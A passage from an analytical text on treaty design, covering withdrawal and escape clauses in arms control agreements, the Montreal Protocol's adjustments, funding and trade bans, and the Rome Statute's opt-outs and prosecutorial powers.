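These studies may not apply to security treaties. Rosendorff and Milner note that the 1972 treaty on missile defences, most of the SALT agreements and the treaty on intermediate-range missiles had no escape clauses. They suggest that leaders face fewer sudden demands from voters and industries over arms control than over trade. The armed forces, which have the most at stake, may also help negotiate the treaty, so they can raise objections before anyone signs.

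Their model suggests another possible reason. It assumes that both states can return to their earlier positions after a suspension. A government can lower a tariff again once a recession ends, and its partner has lost only some sales in the meantime. A state that suspends a limit on weapons may keep the weapons it builds and will certainly keep what it learns by building them. If a single suspension can bring a lasting advantage, a cost high enough to prevent false claims may also deter a state in real difficulty from using the clause. Rivals may also be unwilling to wait to see whether the state resumes compliance. Some arms treaties deal with emergencies by letting a member withdraw after giving notice, which at least frees its rivals to respond.

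## The right to leave

An escape clause suspends an obligation, whereas withdrawal ends a state's membership. If one state leaves a two-party treaty, the treaty ends for both, but the remaining members of a larger treaty usually stay bound to one another.

The option to withdraw also limits what hard enforcement can achieve. In the worked example on escape costs, the state left the treaty when the cost of using the clause exceeded about 10.3. Penalties for breach have a similar limit, because a state that can leave freely will do so rather than accept a penalty that outweighs the value of its membership. Negotiators can raise this limit by making withdrawal slower or more costly, but reluctant states may then refuse to join.

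### Leaving under the Vienna Convention

Article 54 of the Vienna Convention lets a state leave a treaty on the terms the treaty sets, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, Article 56 presumes that members may not leave. A state can overcome this presumption by showing that the parties meant to allow withdrawal or that the nature of the treaty implies it. It must then give twelve months' notice.

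The lawyers who prepared Article 56 disagreed about which treaties imply a right to leave. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, recounts that one of them, Humphrey Waldock, proposed letting states leave trade agreements and alliances but not peace and disarmament treaties. The final article lists no types of treaty, so governments still argue over individual cases. When North Korea tried to leave the main UN treaty on civil and political rights in 1997, the committee that monitors the treaty concluded that no member could withdraw. The UN Secretary-General believed North Korea could leave only if every other party consented. In 2000 North Korea sent the committee its overdue report, apparently accepting that it was still a member.

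Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee, but only if the original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's attempt to use this rule to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia on dams along the Danube. A government that fears new threats or technologies would be unwise to rely on Article 62 and will probably want a withdrawal clause.

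A departing state stays bound until its withdrawal takes effect and remains responsible afterwards for earlier breaches, so it cannot legally avoid a penalty for past conduct by leaving. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, notes that a state can revoke its notice of withdrawal at any time before the withdrawal takes effect, as South Africa did after announcing that it would leave the International Criminal Court.

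### Supreme interests and notice periods

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty let either side leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had "jeopardized its supreme interests". The departing side had to describe those events and give six months' notice. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles also required six months' notice. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, had similar terms but required only three months' notice.

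Under this formula, the departing state judges its own reasons. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, quotes Abram Chayes, later a leading member of the managerial school, who pointed out in 1972 that the state itself decides whether the events are extraordinary, whether they relate to the treaty and whether they threaten its supreme interests. Other members can dispute its reasons, but the clause gives them no power to keep it in. The formula still requires more than most withdrawal clauses, which let a state leave by sending a short letter without any explanation. A stated reason may also show other members what they could offer to change the state's mind.

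Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, studied withdrawal clauses in a random sample of 142 treaties, most of them between two states. Sixty percent had such a clause, including almost all the human rights agreements but fewer than half of the security agreements. Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, reports that 70 percent of the agreements in a larger sample had withdrawal provisions, while only 19 percent had escape clauses. Only 13 agreements had no withdrawal provision, escape clause, or expiry date.

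A treaty can delay departures with a waiting period, which prevents members from leaving in the early years, or a notice period, which makes them announce their departure in advance. The Paris climate agreement has both. President Trump said in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but no member could give notice until three years after the agreement took effect, and withdrawal then took another year. The United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after a presidential election that Trump lost, and his successor brought it back 107 days later. When Trump gave notice again in January 2025, the waiting period was over, so the United States left after one year.

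Koremenos and Nau found longer notice periods in treaties with an enforcement problem, where members are tempted to cheat, and longer waiting periods in treaties with a commitment problem, where a government may later want to abandon a policy it now supports. Helfer takes these results as evidence that negotiators adapt exit terms to the problem they face.

The best-known arms treaties fit this pattern poorly. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper on how a treaty limiting AI might end, Finke (2026) places a four-month notice period at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements that Koremenos and Nau analysed. The NPT and New START require three months' notice, which is therefore shorter than in most of those agreements, although the temptation to cheat on a nuclear treaty can be very strong. One possible reason is that governments will not promise to wait a year when they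 believe their survival is at stake.

### How exit rights affect joining and trust

If flexibility works like insurance, as Helfer suggests, a right to leave should bring in more members and deeper commitments but make every promise less reliable. Strict exit rules are better at first because they discourage uncommitted states from joining, but permissive rules are better later because they let out members that would otherwise break the treaty repeatedly. Negotiators usually have to write one clause for both purposes.

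Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals between 1945 and 2004 among 5,416 multilateral agreements, but only 191 of the agreements lost a member this way. Withdrawal is thus a normal part of treaty practice, though it occurs in only a small share of treaties. The count covers only departures, so it cannot be used to test whether exit clauses attract members.

*International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* casts doubt on the claim that exit rights produce deeper commitments. In its economic model, the degree of cooperation affects how likely a government is to renege later, and the possibility of exit makes it best to start with less cooperation. However, the model compares governments that might leave with governments that never would, whereas Helfer compares treaties with and without a lawful way out. A government without a lawful way out can still break its promise.

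Leaving also has drawbacks that treaties do not specify. Schmidt (2023), in *Damaged Relations*, compared how often other states ratified agreements with a withdrawing state before and after it left. The treaty's remaining members ratified 7 to 8 percent fewer agreements with the state that left, while states outside the treaty did not change their behaviour. The effect was larger when the withdrawal attracted more public attention. A loss of this size might discourage a government from leaving over a minor grievance, but it probably would not stop one that fears for its survival.

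### Three withdrawals and a suspension

North Korea gave notice in March 1993 that it would leave the NPT, after international inspectors asked to examine two suspected nuclear waste sites. The other members had three months to respond. The UN Security Council urged North Korea to reconsider, and the United States opened direct talks. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, a day before it would have taken effect. In a 1994 deal with the United States, it froze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and a promise of new reactors.

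That deal collapsed in late 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it declared that it would leave the NPT the next day, because only one day of its old notice remained. The Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice but does not provide for pausing one, so other governments had good grounds to insist on another three months' notice. The International Atomic Energy Agency reported North Korea to the Security Council in February, but the Council did not act before those three months ran out. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate, according to Finke, but the dispute over North Korea's legal status has not stopped its weapons programme.

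The United States gave notice in December 2001 that it would leave the ABM Treaty, saying that it needed defences against terrorists and hostile states with missiles. Russia could not change the decision, but it used the six-month notice period to secure a new treaty on offensive weapons. The two presidents signed it in May 2002, limiting each side to 1,700 to 2,200 deployed strategic warheads by the end of 2012. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June. The next day Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, an earlier arms treaty that had never entered into force. The United States therefore lost little at first. In 2018, however, President Putin presented several new nuclear weapons as a response to the American withdrawal.

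The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States had accused Russia of violating it since 2014, and in February 2019 gave notice that it would leave in six months unless Russia destroyed the missiles in question. Russia denied the breach and kept them. NATO governments used the six months to plan their response, but the notice period did not preserve the treaty's limits, because the United States suspended its obligations at once over the alleged breach and Russia did the same. The United States tested a missile of the banned type on 18 August, 16 days after the treaty ended.

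New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and provided for inspections and data exchanges. It allowed withdrawal with three months' notice but had no clause for suspending participation. In February 2023 Russia announced that it was suspending its participation, without that notice, citing American support for Ukraine. It said it would still observe the limits on weapons. The United States called the suspension legally invalid and withheld its own data in response.

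New START's expiry date gave both sides much longer notice. The treaty was to last ten years, with one possible extension of up to five. The two governments agreed to the full extension in 2021, so they had five years to negotiate a successor, but they had none in place when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

### Bargaining and distrust

Fearon's model implies that an easy exit should make states bargain less stubbornly before they sign, because they are not committing for as long. It may make them bargain harder afterwards. Helfer expects threats to leave to be most useful when states want a common rule but disagree about which one, such as which language to use for air traffic control. No state gains by secretly breaking such a rule. A member that dislikes it can threaten to leave, and the others can use the notice period to offer better terms. Organisations that depend on one member's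 money are also vulnerable to such threats. The United States left the International Labour Organization in the 1970s and the UN's cultural agency, UNESCO, in the 1980s, and rejoined each after the organisation had changed its behaviour.

A threat to leave an arms treaty is credible only if the state would be better off outside. In the earlier weapons example, each state gets 3 a year if both hold back and 1 if both build. Neither would want to leave openly, because its rival would then build too. Suppose a new technology means that A would get 3.5 if both built. A would gain 0.5 a year by leaving, while B would lose 2, so B should be willing to offer A enough to stay. If A would also lose more than 0.5 a year by leaving, for instance in trade, its threat would not be credible and the original terms would stay in place. But if A could get 6 outside the treaty, it would gain 3 by leaving,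 and B would not offer that much to avoid losing 2.

*When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* argues that one departure should not cause alarm, but several close together can hasten an organisation's end. A dominant regional power may also use its departure to press for reform.

Easy exit is more likely to cause distrust when a departing state could gain a lead that others cannot make up in time. All members remain bound during the notice period, so a rival is not yet allowed to build banned weapons, though it can plan, consult allies and do any research the treaty allows. That may be enough if both sides start from the same position, but not if the departing state has already prepared in secret.

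Easy exit could still improve a treaty if the least cooperative members left. Helfer describes an experiment in which players in a prisoner's dilemma could quit for a fixed payment. Cooperative players earned less in the game, so the researchers expected them to leave more often, but more of the uncooperative players left. A trade agreement might work better without uncooperative members, but an arms treaty may be worth little without them because they are often the states whose weapons the others fear most.

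## Grace periods, adjustments and trade bans in the Montreal Protocol

A state has more reason to join a treaty and stay in it if the members refuse to trade with outsiders. The 1987 Montreal Protocol relies partly on this threat. It phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans, insulating foam and fire extinguishers. These chemicals destroy the ozone in the upper atmosphere that shields people from ultraviolet radiation, which causes skin cancer. The treaty has 198 parties, including every member of the United Nations. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, the parties have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances.

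Under Barrett's coalition model, a treaty this demanding should not be able to keep every country in. The negotiators combined several concessions with the threat of trade bans, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

### Limits that tighten without ratification

The original text, published by Britain's Foreign and Commonwealth Office as *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), started with moderate cuts. Industrialised members had to freeze their production and consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then reduce them to 80 percent from July 1993 and 50 percent from July 1998. Consumption meant production plus imports minus exports, so the limits also bound countries that made no CFCs. The cut to 50 percent would go ahead unless two-thirds of the members voting, representing at least two-thirds of the members' consumption, decided otherwise.

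Members can tighten the limits on a listed chemical by adjustment. They first seek consensus, and if that fails they can decide by a two-thirds vote. The decision binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it.

*1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), a consolidated text that includes later changes, lists seven rounds of adjustments and five of amendments up to 2018. Adjustments lowered the CFC limit for industrialised members to 25 percent of 1986 levels in 1994 and zero in 1996. These changes did not require a new ratification, so governments that had ratified a treaty to halve their CFC use by 1998 had to end that use in 1996 instead.

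The voting rules limit what a majority can impose. In 1987 the two-thirds majority had to represent at least half of the members' consumption, which protected the largest users. The current rule requires a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of developing members and a majority of the rest, so either group can block a change. The treaty allows no reservations. A member that loses a vote can leave with a year's notice once it has been under the CFC limits for four years. But an adjustment may take effect before the year is over, and the state will face the trade bans on nonparties once it leaves.

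### Later deadlines, exemptions and money

Article 5 let a developing country delay its cuts by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person a year. During this grace period, its consumption could not exceed that level, so a country of 100 million people could use up to 30,000 tonnes a year.

Once the delay ended, a country measured its cuts against its average consumption in 1995–97, or against 0.3 kilograms per person if that was lower. This gave countries some reason to use more before 1997, since that would raise their later limits. The 0.3-kilogram cap weakened that incentive, although a populous country that used little could still increase its consumption a great deal. The schedule that members adopted in London in 1990 was to end CFC use in industrialised countries in 2000 and in developing countries ten years later. When members brought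 the industrialised countries' date forward to 1996, the developing countries' deadline stayed at 2010, so the actual gap was fourteen years.

Other states received narrower concessions. A country already building CFC factories in 1987 under existing national legislation could add their output to its 1986 baseline, a provision that suited the Soviet Union's five-year plan. Members of the European Community could meet their consumption limits jointly.

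After a phase-out date, members can still permit production for uses that they agree are essential. They decide this together, whereas the United States claimed the right to judge its own need under the GATT's security exception. DeCanio and Norman (2007), in *Economics of ‘Essential Use Exemptions’ for Metered-dose Inhalers under the Montreal Protocol*, discuss one example, asthma inhalers that use CFCs as a propellant. Such a use qualifies only if it has no "technically and economically feasible" alternative, so members must decide how much more an alternative may cost before it stops being feasible. Methyl bromide, a pesticide, has a separate exemption for "critical" uses. The limits on methyl bromide also exclude quarantine and pre-shipment treatment of goods, so members need no permission for those uses.

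The 1987 text offered developing countries only technical assistance and a general promise to help arrange aid. In 1990 members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay developing countries' "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, meaning the extra expense of switching to other chemicals. Industrialised countries had contributed more than $2.5 billion by 2009 (Barrett 2009, *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*).

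The treaty ties developing countries' obligations to donor funding. A developing member that cannot comply because of inadequate funding or technology transfer can notify the Secretariat. Other members then cannot start the noncompliance procedure against it until they have met and decided what to do. This works like an escape clause, but donors can make its use less likely by paying what they promised.

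### How the trade bans changed the choice to stay out

Article 4 restricts trade with nonparties. Members had to stop importing the main controlled chemicals from them in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. In 1991 members adopted a list of products containing these chemicals, such as refrigerators, car air conditioners and fire extinguishers, that they would also stop importing from nonparties. A nonparty is exempt from the bans if a meeting of the members finds that it obeys the treaty's limits and has submitted the data to prove it. The bans therefore put pressure on states that want to keep using the chemicals, rather than on every state that stays out.

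The treaty also treats a state as a nonparty for any chemical whose limits it has not accepted. A member that refuses to ratify an amendment can therefore lose trade in the chemicals the amendment covers. This partly makes up for the fact that amendments, unlike adjustments, bind only the states that ratify them.

The treaty could take effect only after at least eleven ratifications by states accounting for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. This threshold strengthened the trade bans, as an invented example shows. Suppose switching to substitutes costs a country 5 a year and its own cuts benefit its citizens by 1. Without trade bans, it would lose 4 by joining, so it stays out. Suppose the bans cost an outsider 9 multiplied by the members' share of the world market. If members make up a tenth of the market, the bans cost the country only 0.9, so it still stays out. At the two-thirds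 threshold, the bans cost it 6, more than the 4 it would lose by joining, so it joins.

Switching might cost a poorer country 8. It would lose 7 by joining and 6 by staying out, so the bans alone would not get it to join, but a payment of slightly more than 1 would. Without the bans, the payment would have to exceed 7. A threat to restrict trade can therefore reduce what donors need to pay.

In practice the fund promised to cover the full extra cost of complying. Barrett argues that this ensured developing countries were no worse off in the treaty than they would have been with no treaty, while the trade bans made them worse off if they stayed out. He considers the threat of bans legitimate as well as strong, because every member had a say in the rules and poor countries received compensation.

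Barrett also thinks the threat of trade bans was credible, even though retaliation usually hurts the countries that carry it out. Members of the ozone treaty feared that CFC production would move to countries outside it, so they had their own reasons to restrict trade with those countries. Barrett reports that the bans never had to be imposed. The negotiators had also considered banning products that were made with CFCs but didn't contain them. Experts judged this impracticable, and members never adopted it.

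The bans on trade with nonparties are also much more automatic than the treaty's response to violations. Members must apply the bans without voting on each case, and need a decision only to exempt a state. The 1987 text set no penalty for members that break the rules and left the procedure for handling violations to the members' first meeting.

### Whether the first cuts asked for much

Universal membership could also mean that the treaty required little, as Barrett's 1994 model would suggest. If so, its first targets were just cuts that governments already wanted to make.

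Murdoch and Sandler (1997), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, tested this idea on the cuts in CFC emissions that countries made in the late 1980s. They concluded that the cuts were consistent with a model in which each country acts for its own benefit, taking the others' behaviour as given, and that richer countries cut more. An earlier version of the research, Sandler and Murdoch's *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, found that national income and two measures of countries' preferences explained most of the variation.

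This pattern may be an artifact of the data. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, showed that many of the emission figures were estimates, and that they showed larger cuts than countries reported to the UN. The estimation method also seemed to create a false link between income and cuts. When Wagner repeated the test with the reported data, he rejected the hypothesis of a positive linear relationship.

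Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that policymakers had to rely on the figures available at the time. They added that the UN data could be misleading if major producers stockpiled CFCs before switching their factories to substitutes. The concern about stockpiles is reasonable, but their defence of the older figures is less convincing, because a government needs no international estimate to know roughly how much its own industry produces. Even perfect data would leave some doubt, because countries may have cut emissions early because they expected a treaty to require it soon.

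The objection fits some countries better than others. Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, notes that acting alone was worthwhile for several nations, including the United States. DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, reports that economic arguments significantly influenced the American decision to lead the negotiations. For a country that would have made the cuts anyway, the treaty was not deep in Downs and colleagues' sense.

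Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, estimated what would have happened without the treaty by projecting forward the relationship between CFC production and income in about 30 countries from 1976 to 1988. Production rose with income until a country reached about $16,000 per person in 1986 dollars, and fell after that. On this basis, world production would have tripled over the next fifty years, mostly because poorer countries were growing. If so, the treaty required the most of developing countries, which also received extra time and money.

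Thirteen years of data are a weak basis for a fifty-year projection, especially since scientists reported the Antarctic ozone hole only in 1985. Governments acting separately would probably have responded to that discovery and to better substitutes, so a threefold increase is likely too high. But even a much smaller increase would show that the later CFC ban went well beyond what many developing countries would have done alone.

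The tightening after 1987 supports a compromise between the two views. Rich countries may have begun with cuts that suited them, and then used adjustments to go further as they learned more about the damage and the alternatives. What they learned also made each cut cheaper, so a complete phase-out in 1996, though much stricter than a 50 percent cut, may not have been much harder to achieve.

### When China and India joined

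China and India did not join in 1987, although the grace period and the trade bans were already in the text. Both wanted financial help first. China joined in June 1991 and India in June 1992, after members had agreed to create the Multilateral Fund.

This sequence is good evidence that extra time and the threat of trade bans were not enough for India and China. It doesn't prove that the money was decisive, because the trade bans were also tightening. The original text prohibited only developing members from exporting controlled chemicals to nonparties. Such exports by industrialised members would count towards their own consumption from 1993. The changes agreed in London in 1990 extended the export ban to all members, also from 1993, so India joined about six months before its outside suppliers would have had to stop selling to it. China joined in the same month that members adopted the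 list of banned products. The London changes also gave developing countries a collective veto over adjustments, which would have made the treaty safer for both governments to join.

### Violations in Russia and China

Russia counted as an industrialised country under the treaty, so it had no grace period and could not use the Multilateral Fund. In 1995, during a deep economic crisis, it told the other members that it could not stop producing CFCs by the 1996 deadline. They supported international funding for Russia through the Global Environment Facility, which finances environmental projects, but tied it to better reporting and restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals. With foreign money, Russia closed its CFC factories by the end of 2000, almost five years late.

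The managerial school can cite this case because Russia lacked money and openly admitted its difficulty, while supporters of enforcement can cite the export restrictions. Russia's circumstances and the restrictions both played a part, and the case shows that members can relax a deadline for a violator without giving up the target. This was safe because a few more years of Russian production did limited damage and gave Russia no lasting advantage.

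A secret violation was harder to deal with. In 2018 atmospheric scientists reported that worldwide emissions of CFC-11, a chemical used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although all members should have stopped producing it by 2010. In 2019 researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. China inspected factories and prosecuted some producers, and emissions from the region soon fell. The other members did not impose trade penalties.

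These emissions appear to have come from illegal producers, and there is no good evidence that the Chinese government approved of them. The episode still weakens claims of near-perfect compliance, which rest largely on governments' own reports. Members learned of the problem years late, from a small network of measuring stations that happened to be close enough to detect it.

A similar gap remains between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories release as a by-product. Members discussed the gap at their November 2026 meeting and asked for more analysis. The Ozone Secretariat says they could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures to strengthen the treaty's institutions.

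### The Kigali Amendment

Many manufacturers replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not harm the ozone layer but do warm the climate. In 2016, members adopted an amendment in Kigali, Rwanda, to reduce HFCs. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), the amendment needed only 20 ratifications to take effect and did so in 2019. It set different schedules for four groups of countries.

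| Group | First limit, compared with the baseline | Final limit |
|---|---|---|
| Most industrialised countries | 10% lower from 2019 | 85% lower from 2036 |
| Russia and four other former Soviet states | 5% lower from 2020 | 85% lower from 2036 |
| Most developing countries, including China | Freeze from 2024 | 80% lower from 2045 |
| India and nine other developing countries | Freeze from 2028 | 85% lower from 2047 |

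Countries with very high temperatures can also delay their freeze by four years. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *Looking back on 2025*, no country had made full use of this exemption by the end of that year. The exemption may have reassured governments that feared they would need it, as Helfer's insurance argument suggests, but they may also have asked for more than they needed.

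The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025) recorded 169 ratifications in November 2025. A year later the total was 176, according to allAfrica's news report *Rwanda* (2026). The 22 parties that have not ratified include Algeria, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Equatorial Guinea, Libya and Sudan. China, India and the United States have ratified.

Almost all members have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. In developing countries both began to fall that year, before any of their limits applied. Most of these countries calculate their baselines from their consumption in 2020–22, so the drop may partly reflect heavy buying in those years. Industries may also have prepared early. The first limit for most developing countries is only a freeze, so good compliance so far is little evidence that countries will make the deeper cuts to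 come.

Funding may become a greater problem. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for the Multilateral Fund for 2027–29, of which $360 million was new and the rest was left over from earlier years. Shortly before the decision, allAfrica reported that the members' expert panel had estimated the need at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. If the panel was right, developing members could soon have grounds to say that they lack the funding to comply.

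### Separating the causes

Cheap substitutes probably explain much of how far and how fast industrialised countries cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals. Barrett describes the conditions as unusually favourable. Ozone loss harmed every country, replacing the chemicals cost little compared with the skin cancer deaths it would prevent, and CFC manufacturers were well placed to sell the replacements. The treaty also encouraged companies to develop substitutes, since companies could expect members to ban an old chemical once a good alternative existed. Researchers therefore cannot treat the low cost of substitutes as entirely separate from the treaty.

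China and India waited for the fund before joining, which low costs do not explain. The timing suggests that money was the most important addition for developing countries, while the trade bans made refusal less attractive. The grace period probably made the deadlines achievable, but it had not brought in either country by itself. The right to adjust the limits let states join a modest treaty and tighten it later. Once they had joined, they could not keep the old terms without leaving and facing the trade bans.

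The Kigali Amendment is a partial test of whether the threat of trade bans leads states to join. Its ban on HFC trade with nonparties is not due to begin until 2033, so most states ratified when there was no immediate trade penalty for staying out. Some may have ratified early to avoid the future ban, and developing countries also had access to the fund. If many of the 22 parties that have not yet ratified do so shortly before 2033, that will be better evidence that the bans themselves bring states in.

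## Opt-outs and an independent prosecutor in the Rome Statute

The Montreal Protocol combined concessions with a penalty for staying out, and every major power joined. The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), also offers concessions, and it puts pressure on outsiders because the court can prosecute their citizens for crimes on a member's territory. It has 125 members, but the United States, China, Russia and India have not joined.

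The International Criminal Court began work in 2002. It tries individuals for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and aggression (planning or launching an illegal war). Members must arrest suspects and hand them over, including their own presidents and generals. The statute allows no reservations, so a reluctant state can use only the flexibility that the negotiators wrote into the text.

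### How the court can reach outsiders

A member state or the UN Security Council can refer a situation to the court, or the prosecutor can open an investigation without a referral. To do that, the prosecutor must first persuade three judges that there is a reasonable basis to proceed, but does not need any government's consent. By the end of 2021, prosecutors had opened seven investigations this way, beginning with Kenya in 2010.

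Unless the Security Council refers the situation, the court can prosecute a crime only if it took place on the territory of a state that has accepted the court's jurisdiction or the suspect is a citizen of such a state. A soldier from a nonmember country can therefore face charges for a crime in a member country. The court issued warrants for Russia's President Putin in 2023 and Israel's Prime Minister Netanyahu in 2024, although neither country is a member.

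Opening a case is fairly automatic because prosecutors and judges can do it without a political vote. Arrests are much less automatic because the court has no police. When Putin visited Mongolia in 2024, the government did not arrest him, even though Mongolia is a member of the court.

### What the four powers said in 1998

The conference in Rome adopted the statute by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court* records which states later signed and ratified it.

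| State | Vote in Rome | Later steps | Main positions in 1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Against | Signed in 2000; told the UN in 2002 that it would not join | Opposed jurisdiction over nonparties' citizens and a prosecutor who could act without a referral |
| China | Against | Never signed | Opposed jurisdiction without the consent of the states concerned, the prosecutor's independence, and the rules on civil wars |
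| India | Abstained | Never signed | Opposed the Security Council's powers over the court, the prosecutor's independence, and the omission of nuclear weapons and terrorism |
| Russia | In favour | Signed in 2000; withdrew its signature in 2016 | Wanted a strong role for the Security Council |

American negotiators argued that their country was unusually exposed to prosecution because it stationed troops all over the world. They wanted the court to get a nonparty's consent before trying anyone for official acts on that state's behalf, unless the UN Security Council had referred the case.

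Russia accepted the text in 1998 but later turned against the court, withdrawing its signature two days after the prosecutor's office described the seizure of Crimea as an armed conflict between Russia and Ukraine. Better drafting in Rome could hardly have prevented this. Russia's case fits Helfer's point that governments cannot foresee how a court will apply a treaty to them.

### Priority for national courts

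The court must leave a case to any state that is genuinely investigating or prosecuting it. This rule protects nonparties as well as members and is valuable to a country with working courts. In 2020 the prosecutor closed an inquiry into British soldiers in Iraq. She had found reason to believe that some had committed war crimes, but could not conclude that British authorities were shielding them.

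However, the ICC's judges decide whether a national effort is genuine. In 2023 they let an investigation in the Philippines resume over the government's objection that its own inquiries were enough. Giving priority to national courts therefore makes a trial in The Hague less likely without giving a government the final say. This safeguard did not satisfy the United States, which also rejected outside review of its security claims at the WTO.

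### Deferral by the Security Council

In a 1994 draft, the UN's International Law Commission proposed that the court should need the Security Council's permission to prosecute cases arising from a threat to peace that the Council was already handling. Any permanent member could have blocked such a case with its veto. The final text reversed this rule, so that under Article 16 the court must defer a case for twelve months only if the Council adopts a resolution asking it to. The Council can renew the request. A single permanent member can therefore no longer block a case alone, but it can veto a deferral.

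In 2002 the United States threatened to end UN peacekeeping in Bosnia, and the Council used this power to ask the court not to pursue peacekeepers from nonparties for a year. The Council renewed the request in 2003, but in 2004 the United States gave up on a second renewal because it lacked the votes. In 2013 Kenya's supporters sought a deferral for its president and deputy president but got only seven of the nine votes they needed.

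Article 16, which lets the UN Security Council defer cases, gave the United States and China less control than they wanted. It also made the statute worse for India, which has no permanent seat on the Council and objected to letting the Council refer or block cases at all. A stronger deferral power would have pleased the United States and China but given India another reason not to join.

### The seven-year opt-out for war crimes

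Article 124 lets a joining state exclude war crimes committed by its citizens or on its territory from the court's jurisdiction for seven years. In Rome, the five permanent members of the Security Council had been ready to support a broader version that lasted ten years and also covered crimes against humanity.

The American delegation complained that the clause left outsiders worse off than members. For seven years, it would protect American soldiers accused of war crimes in member countries, but only if the United States joined and made the declaration. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, this gave the United States a reason to join. But the protection would have expired, and membership would have exposed Americans to prosecution for acts at home and obliged the government to hand over its own citizens. The United States could also protect its soldiers in other ways, such as through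 agreements in which other governments promised not to surrender them. It signed about a hundred of these in the following years.

Only three of the 127 states that have ever joined used Article 124. France, which had pressed for the clause out of concern for its peacekeepers, made a declaration when it ratified in 2000. CJAD's *French Republic*, a summary of French law on the court, confirms that France withdrew the declaration in 2008. The opt-out seems to have been insurance that France turned out not to need. Colombia, which was fighting a long civil war, used the clause from 2002 to 2009.

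Ukraine signed the Rome Statute in 2000 but took 24 years to ratify it. ZMINA (2025), a Ukrainian human rights organisation, attributes the delay partly to a stated need to amend the constitution and to myths about how the court works. Ukraine's declaration excludes war crimes by its own citizens from the court's jurisdiction until the end of 2031, but not crimes by others on its territory, so the court can still prosecute Russians. Lawyers dispute whether a state may exclude crimes by its citizens without also excluding crimes on its territory, and whether Ukraine can limit the jurisdiction it accepted before it joined.

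France and Ukraine are reasonable evidence that an opt-out can help persuade a state with serious military commitments to join, though neither case proves that the opt-out was decisive. Britain, a permanent member of the UN Security Council with troops abroad, joined without using one.

In 2015 the members agreed to delete Article 124, but the deletion takes effect only after seven-eighths of them (110 of the current 125) ratify it. *Rome Statute and other agreements*, a page by the Assembly of States Parties, through which member governments oversee the court, lists 28 ratifications. The clause is therefore still available to any of the four powers.

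### The exemption for aggression

The negotiators in Rome listed aggression as a crime but could not agree on a definition. Members added one in 2010, and the court gained the power to apply it in 2018. The statute, published by the Assembly of States Parties, lets members opt out of the court's jurisdiction over aggression by declaration, as Kenya and Guatemala have done. It also bars the court from prosecuting aggression by a nonparty's citizens or on its territory unless the Security Council refers the case.

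This is close to the exemption the United States wanted for war crimes in 1998, but it came twelve years too late to affect the decision at Rome and applied to only one crime. It only partly met China's objections. China thought the Council should decide whether an act of aggression had occurred, but the prosecutor can proceed with the judges' approval if the Council has made no finding after six months.

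The exemption also removed a reason to join, because a state could get complete protection by staying out. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the court could investigate war crimes there, but the exemption prevented it from charging Russian leaders with starting the war. In 2025 Ukraine and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, agreed to set up a separate tribunal for that purpose.

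### Two readings of who joined

Simmons and Danner (2010), in *Credible Commitments and the International Criminal Court*, found that the states that joined most readily were those least at risk of a case and those most at risk, meaning countries with recent civil wars and weak institutions for holding leaders to account. It is surprising that the high-risk states joined, because a court that prosecutes leaders should appeal least to the leaders most likely to commit crimes. Violent states with better ways to hold leaders accountable at home tended to stay out.

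Simmons and Danner explain this as a credible commitment. A government in a civil war may want to promise restraint so that rebels will negotiate, but the rebels have no reason to believe it. By joining the court, the government increases its own risk of punishment for atrocities, which makes its promise somewhat more believable. They also found that joining was associated with tentative steps towards peace in the countries least able to make believable promises. On this reading, strong enforcement attracts some risky states because it could be used against them.

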